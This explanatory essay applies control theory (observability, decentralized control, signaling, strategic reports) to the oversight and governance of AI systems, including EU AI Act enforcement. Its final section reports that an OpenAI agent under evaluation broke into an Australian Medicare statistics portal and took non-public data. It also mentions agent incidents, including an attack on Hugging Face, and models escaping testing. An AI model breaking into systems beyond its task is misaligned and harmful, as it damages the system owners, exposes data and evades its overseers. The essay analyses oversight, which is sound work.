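The linear model needs only a small change. As in *A Class of LTI Distributed Observers for LTI Plants* (2014), each stakeholder $i$ gets its own input matrix and its own output matrix:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + \sum_i B_i\,u_i(t), \qquad y_i(t) = C_i\,x(t)$$

The system is observable to stakeholder $i$ if $(A, C_i)$ is observable. It is observable to the group if it is observable with all the $C_i$ stacked together. Take the four agents with identical workers, and suppose that one company reads worker 2 and another reads the reviewer:

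| Readings available | Rank | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 2 only | 2 | The planner and worker 2 |
| Reviewer only | 3 | The planner, the sum of the workers and the reviewer |
| Both, pooled | 4 | All four agents |

Neither company can work out worker 3's deviation alone. But the reviewer's operator knows the sum of the workers' deviations, so it only needs the other company to share worker 2's starting value. Companies that refuse to share their logs might still be willing to share a single number.

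Each company also has to know what the others have done to the system, because the observability test assumes known inputs. Suppose everyone starts on task, but worker 3's owner secretly pushes it by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The reviewer's readings are then the same as if the planner had started with a deviation of 1 and nobody had intervened. A company that saw only the reviewer would blame the planner. It could correct the mistake with worker 2's readings, because an off-task planner would have affected worker 2 as well.

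Controllability is divided among stakeholders in the same way. An operator at the planner can move the group in three independent directions, an operator at worker 2 can move it in two, and together they can move it in all four. Two companies can combine their data by copying each other's readings, but combining their inputs is harder because they have to agree on a target and on who does what at each step.

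### Sensors and inputs in different hands

Stakeholders often can't pool their data, for legal or commercial reasons. In 1973 Wang and Davison worked out what linear controllers can achieve when each one sees only its own measurements. If controller $i$ applies the rule $u_i = K_i y_i$, the system follows

$$x(t+1) = \Big(A + \sum_i B_i K_i C_i\Big)\,x(t)$$

A fixed mode is an eigenvalue that this matrix keeps whatever the gains $K_i$ are. With a single central controller, the fixed modes are the eigenvalues of the uncontrollable and unobservable parts of the system. Dividing the information among several controllers can add more fixed modes.

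Suppose that one company can instruct the planner and worker 2 but reads only the reviewer, while a second company reads worker 2 but cannot instruct any agent. Together, they can steer and observe all four agents. But if the workers start with opposite deviations, the reviewer's readings stay at zero, so the first company has nothing to respond to. The second company sees the problem but cannot act on it. The gap between the workers halves at each step, just as it would without either company. If the workers' deviations did not shrink on their own, the gap would never close, even though the second company could see it and the first could correct it.

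Wang and Davison showed that if fixed gains cannot move a mode, no linear time-invariant controllers with the same division of information can move it either, even if they have memory. They also showed that such controllers can bring every other mode as close as desired to any chosen value, provided that complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs. Such controllers can therefore stabilize the system if and only if every fixed mode dies out by itself.

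The 1973 proofs omitted a difficult step, the induction from one controller or mode to many. *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (Alavian and Rotkowitz, 2017) supplied it and extended both results to any rule about which controllers may use which measurements. By its definition of fixed modes, giving a controller access to one more sensor can remove fixed modes but never add any. In the example, the second company only has to pass on worker 2's readings. Alavian and Rotkowitz also note that nonlinear or time-varying controllers may be able to move some modes that ordinary linear controllers cannot.

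### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Fixed modes limit what divided controllers can achieve. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that even when such controllers can do well, their best strategy may be very different from the standard one. His example has two controllers with the same aim, linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. It differs from the standard problem only in that the second controller does not know what the first one observed.

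The state starts at a random value with mean zero and variance 25. The first controller sees it exactly and can move it by $u_1$ at a cost of $0.04\,u_1^2$. The second sees the result with an error of variance 1 and can move it for free. Both want to minimise the expected sum of the first controller's cost and the square of the final deviation. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, give these figures:

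| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The first controller removes the whole deviation | 1 |
| The first does nothing, and the second subtracts its best estimate | 0.9615 |
| The best linear rules | 0.96 |
| The first moves the state to 4 or −4, and the second guesses which | Below 0.3742 |
| The second controller also knows the starting state | 0 |

In the fourth strategy, the first controller moves every positive state to 4 and every negative state to −4, at an average cost of about 0.363. The two possible values are then eight noise standard deviations apart, so the second controller almost never confuses them and can remove nearly all of the deviation. The first controller's action serves as a message, because it makes the state easy to read instead of small. No linear rule can do this as well.

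Nobody has found a formula for the best strategy, even in this two-step problem. Giving the second controller a perfect copy of the first's observation would reduce the cost to zero, but Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core difficulty can remain even when the controllers have a separate line of communication. They also show that nonlinear strategies can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor when the noise is bounded instead of normally distributed.

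In longer chains, a small change in uncertainty can require a completely different division of labour, even among controllers that agree on everything. Zhu and Başar put a third controller between the two and allowed only linear rules for the controllers that send signals. They found three locally best ways to divide the work. The first controller can do nearly all of it, the last can do nearly all of it, or the first two can share the early corrections. When the starting variance is 25, the objective the controllers minimise is about 6% lower with sharing than with either alternative. Below a variance of about 21.9, the first controller should do nearly all the work, and above about 28.2, the last should.

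An AI agent that edits a draft is in a similar position to the first controller, because its edit changes both the draft and what the next agent can infer from it.

### Planning with separate records

In a decentralized POMDP, several agents share one reward, but each acts on its own record of observations. A single planner may work out all their policies in advance. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, posted online in 2013 but dating from the early 2000s) proves that with two or more agents and a finite deadline, this planning problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and every algorithm for it most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Planning for one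 agent is PSPACE-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm either.

Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle about covering a large square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment shows each of two agents one random position in the grid, and each agent names a tile without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position or mismatched tiles for neighbouring positions. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. A grid about a million squares wide takes only 80 steps to play, because the environment reveals the positions one binary digit at a time, but the agents' policies have to cover about a trillion squares. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would only need two tiles that fit together.

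Bernstein and colleagues also consider agents whose combined observations always reveal the exact state. Planning takes polynomial time if the agents pool their observations, but the problem is NEXP-complete again if three or more agents keep them separate. A group may therefore have enough data to determine the state and still be unable to plan well, because no member has all the data when it has to act. These are worst-case results, and groups whose tasks barely interact should be much easier to plan for.

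### When the aims differ

Now let two stakeholders adjust the same number, with targets of 0 and 1. At each step, each of them corrects 0.4 of the error it sees:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), \qquad u_1 = 0.4\,(0 - x), \qquad u_2 = 0.4\,(1 - x)$$

This simplifies to $x(t+1) = 0.2\,x(t) + 0.4$, which settles at 0.5. Either stakeholder alone would reach its target, but together they hold the state halfway between the two targets, with one pushing by −0.2 and the other by 0.2 at every step. Someone who measured only $x$ would see a steady system and no sign of a conflict.

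With gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ in place of 0.4, the state settles at $k_2/(k_1+k_2)$, so each stakeholder can bring the state closer to its own target by raising its gain. If the second doubles its gain to 0.8, the state moves to 0.67. The state settles only if the gains add up to less than 2. A stakeholder who acted alone with a gain of 1.1 would overshoot slightly and then settle, so testing each controller separately would not reveal a problem. But if both use 1.1, the state swings from one side of the midpoint to the other, and each swing is 20% larger than the last.

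*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes modelling conflicts between AI systems as games and looking for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Such an equilibrium can be bad for both sides. Suppose the state is at 0.5, and one stakeholder wants it at 0 while the other wants it at 1. Each stakeholder's loss is the squared distance between the state and its target, plus the square of its own push. If neither pushes, each has a loss of 0.25. If only one pushes, it can reduce its loss to 0.125, so each has a reason to push. In equilibrium they push by 0.5 in opposite directions, the state does not move, and each has a loss of 0.5. Both would benefit from an agreement not to push, but to enforce it they would have to see each other's pushes as well as the state.

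Both stakeholders pass the test for controllability, since each could bring $x$ to any value in one step if the other did nothing. A stakeholder with a rival needs a guarantee that holds whatever the rival does, and whether it has one depends on how strong the two inputs are. If one side can push by at most 1 per step and the other by at most 0.6, the stronger side can always bring the state to within 0.6 of its target and keep it there, while the weaker side can't guarantee anything.

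Neither kind of guarantee helps decide whose target should take priority. Whether a target is legitimate depends on laws, contracts and the consent of the people affected, which the matrices don't include. Controllability requires that the inputs can take the system to every state, including states that only an attacker would want. A thief with the planner's password has the same $B$ as the rightful operator, so making a system easier to control also makes it more important who holds the inputs.

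### Reports from people with an interest

Stakeholders often have to ask each other for their targets and readings, and they may answer strategically, choosing what to report for its effect. A strategic report differs from a corrupted sensor reading because it depends on what the recipient will do with it.

Suppose three stakeholders want a setting to be 0, 0.3 and 1, and an operator uses the average of the values they report. Honest reports give 0.43, but the third stakeholder can raise the average to 1 by reporting 2.7. If the operator uses the median instead, the setting is 0.3 and no stakeholder can gain by exaggerating, because a false report either leaves the median where it is or moves it away from that stakeholder's target. This works when the setting is a single number and each stakeholder prefers values closer to its own target, and it assumes that these three are the right people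 to ask.

Reports about the state are harder to fix. Suppose a company knows its agent's deviation, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and reports it to a regulator. The regulator corrects the agent by its best estimate of the deviation, but the company wants every correction to be 0.1 smaller than the deviation. If the regulator believed every report, the company would report 0.1 too little. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the company would report even less, and so on.

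The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed reports of this kind in 1982 and found that only coarse categories are credible. In this example there can be at most two, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", which lead to corrections of 0.35 and 0.85. A company whose agent is at exactly 0.7 wants a correction of 0.6, which is equally far from both corrections, so it is indifferent between them. If the company wanted corrections to be smaller by 0.25 or more, its reports would carry no information. A better sensor at the company would not help, since the company already knows the exact value, so the regulator needs its own sensor or a way to punish false reports.

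### Control theory as a model for governance

Several writers have proposed framing AI governance in terms of control theory. The obvious objection is that nobody has defined the state of a society that uses AI or modeled how it changes, and people disagree about the target.

Perrier's proposed Alignment Control Stack has ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour up to groups of agents and public policy. For each layer, researchers would specify the state, the signals they can measure and the available inputs. This is useful because interventions at different layers affect each other. For example, poor training data can undermine a filter on the model's output.

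The mathematical example in the paper is much weaker. It links a model's parameters $w$ to a safety score $y$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$$

Here $u_t$ is a training update, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. Perrier estimates the parameters with a Kalman filter and cites the separation principle as a guarantee that the filter and the controller are jointly optimal. But $A$ is the identity matrix, so every row of the observability matrix is the same and its rank is 1. If the model has two or more parameters with independent noise, the filter's uncertainty grows without limit and the equation for its long-run gain has no solution. The method works if only the score matters, because the score is functionally observable, but it can't regulate the parameters of even a very small neural network through that score.

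Perrier replies to the objection about complexity that stochastic and robust control were made for uncertain systems. They were, but they need a probability distribution for the errors or a limit on their size, and nobody has either for the effects of a language model on society. Perrier answers the objection that AI systems exploit any goal people write down by saying that this affects every method based on optimisation. That is also true, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing the target.

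*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) gives institutions a larger role. The state includes the model, its users and the organisations around them. Auditors track fairness, human autonomy, mental workload and the clarity of explanations. If one of these measures crosses its threshold, someone intervenes, for example by requiring more human review or restoring an earlier version of the model. The scheme's strength is that an organisation has to write down a measure, a threshold and a response for each value it claims to hold.

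Autonomy is difficult to measure. Basir defines it as the share of decisions that are not made by automation alone, and requires at least 0.8 in a hospital example. If software makes 150 of a hospital's 1,000 decisions without human review, the hospital scores 0.85 and passes. But Basir counts only "meaningful" human review, so if staff approved 600 of the other 850 decisions after a one-second glance, the score might be 0.25. Basir also gives a second formula for autonomy, based on forced and irreversible actions, and a hospital could pass under one formula and fail under the other.

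Stakeholders' demands can also be incompatible. Basir's rule for mitigation is to choose the smallest intervention that brings the system back within all the limits. If one group insists that a quantity stay below 0.4 and another that it stay above 0.6, no intervention can do that. Basir leaves such decisions to a governance board that hears from the people affected, which seems sensible, but the board then settles the dispute through its own procedures, and control theory is used only for monitoring.

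Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses the theory more modestly in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats accidents as failures of control. Her method starts with a list of losses to prevent and a diagram of who controls whom and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, analysts ask whether harm could follow if someone fails to take it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. They then look for causes, such as a controller who misunderstands the situation.

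The objection applies least to Leveson's method because the method needs neither equations nor a complete definition of the state. However, it doesn't give probabilities or prove that the analysts have thought of everything. People still have to agree on which losses to prevent, though this is usually easier than agreeing on an ideal society.

### The European Commission's sensors and inputs

In control terms, a legal power is an input and a right to information is a sensor. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission both kinds of authority over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these companies have been required since August 2025 to maintain technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that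 on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Commission's AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent providers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers answer such requests with their own accounts, which have all the problems of strategic reporting. The Commission can get its own measurements by running evaluations. But its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers were about to start, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), so the Commission will probably have to rely on providers' accounts most of the time.

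Fines act on the company, which then has to change the model, and their effect depends on the chance of detection. If the Commission detected one violation in ten, a fine of 3% of turnover would have an expected cost of 0.3% of turnover. If better sensors let it detect half of them, the expected cost would rise to 1.5%, making the same fine five times as strong a deterrent.

In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents caused by their agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that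 the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Even under this broad reading, the Commission could enforce the Act only after a model had escaped. Punto Informatico notes that the reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

The public can also act as a sensor. An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, and people can report violations through a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Complaints can reveal what a company would prefer not to report, but they arrive after the harm, and only if the victim knows about it.

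Audits happen at intervals. If a problem is equally likely to start on any day, a yearly audit that misses nothing will find it after six months on average. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its records, might find it within days. The evaluator depends on the company for access, and perhaps for pay, so the reports may not be fully independent. The evaluator also needs to be able to report directly to someone who can act. If the evaluator can see a dangerous training run but not stop it, and the regulator can stop it but doesn't know about it, they are in the same position as the two companies with the fixed mode.

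### The Medicare breach

A case in Australia shows how long it can take for information to get from the people who have it to the people who can use it. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, give these dates in Australian time:

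| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies learn of it | 92 |

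The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California when it happened. The email came 83 days later if both dates are in the same time zone.

OpenAI had the records of the breach but could not repair the portal, and Services Australia, which could, had not noticed the breach. Nothing connected the two until the email, which went to an address for public tips. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and had since learned that it is better to report partial information.

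The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. A reporting deadline that ran from the day a company discovers a breach could have removed most of the last 29 days of the delay, and more if OpenAI knew before 12 August. Such a deadline could not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed. The evidence was in the company's records from the first day, but nobody had looked. Kalman's definition of observability requires only that the data determine the state, however long it takes someone to examine them. OpenAI has since been using about 7,000 dedicated processors to help search some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

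The agent was an unreleased model under evaluation. If the same thing happened in Europe, the regulator could act once the agent had affected the EU market, according to the Commission official's reading of the AI Act. But the regulator would first have to hear about it from the developer or the victim, and in the Australian case the victim did not know about it.
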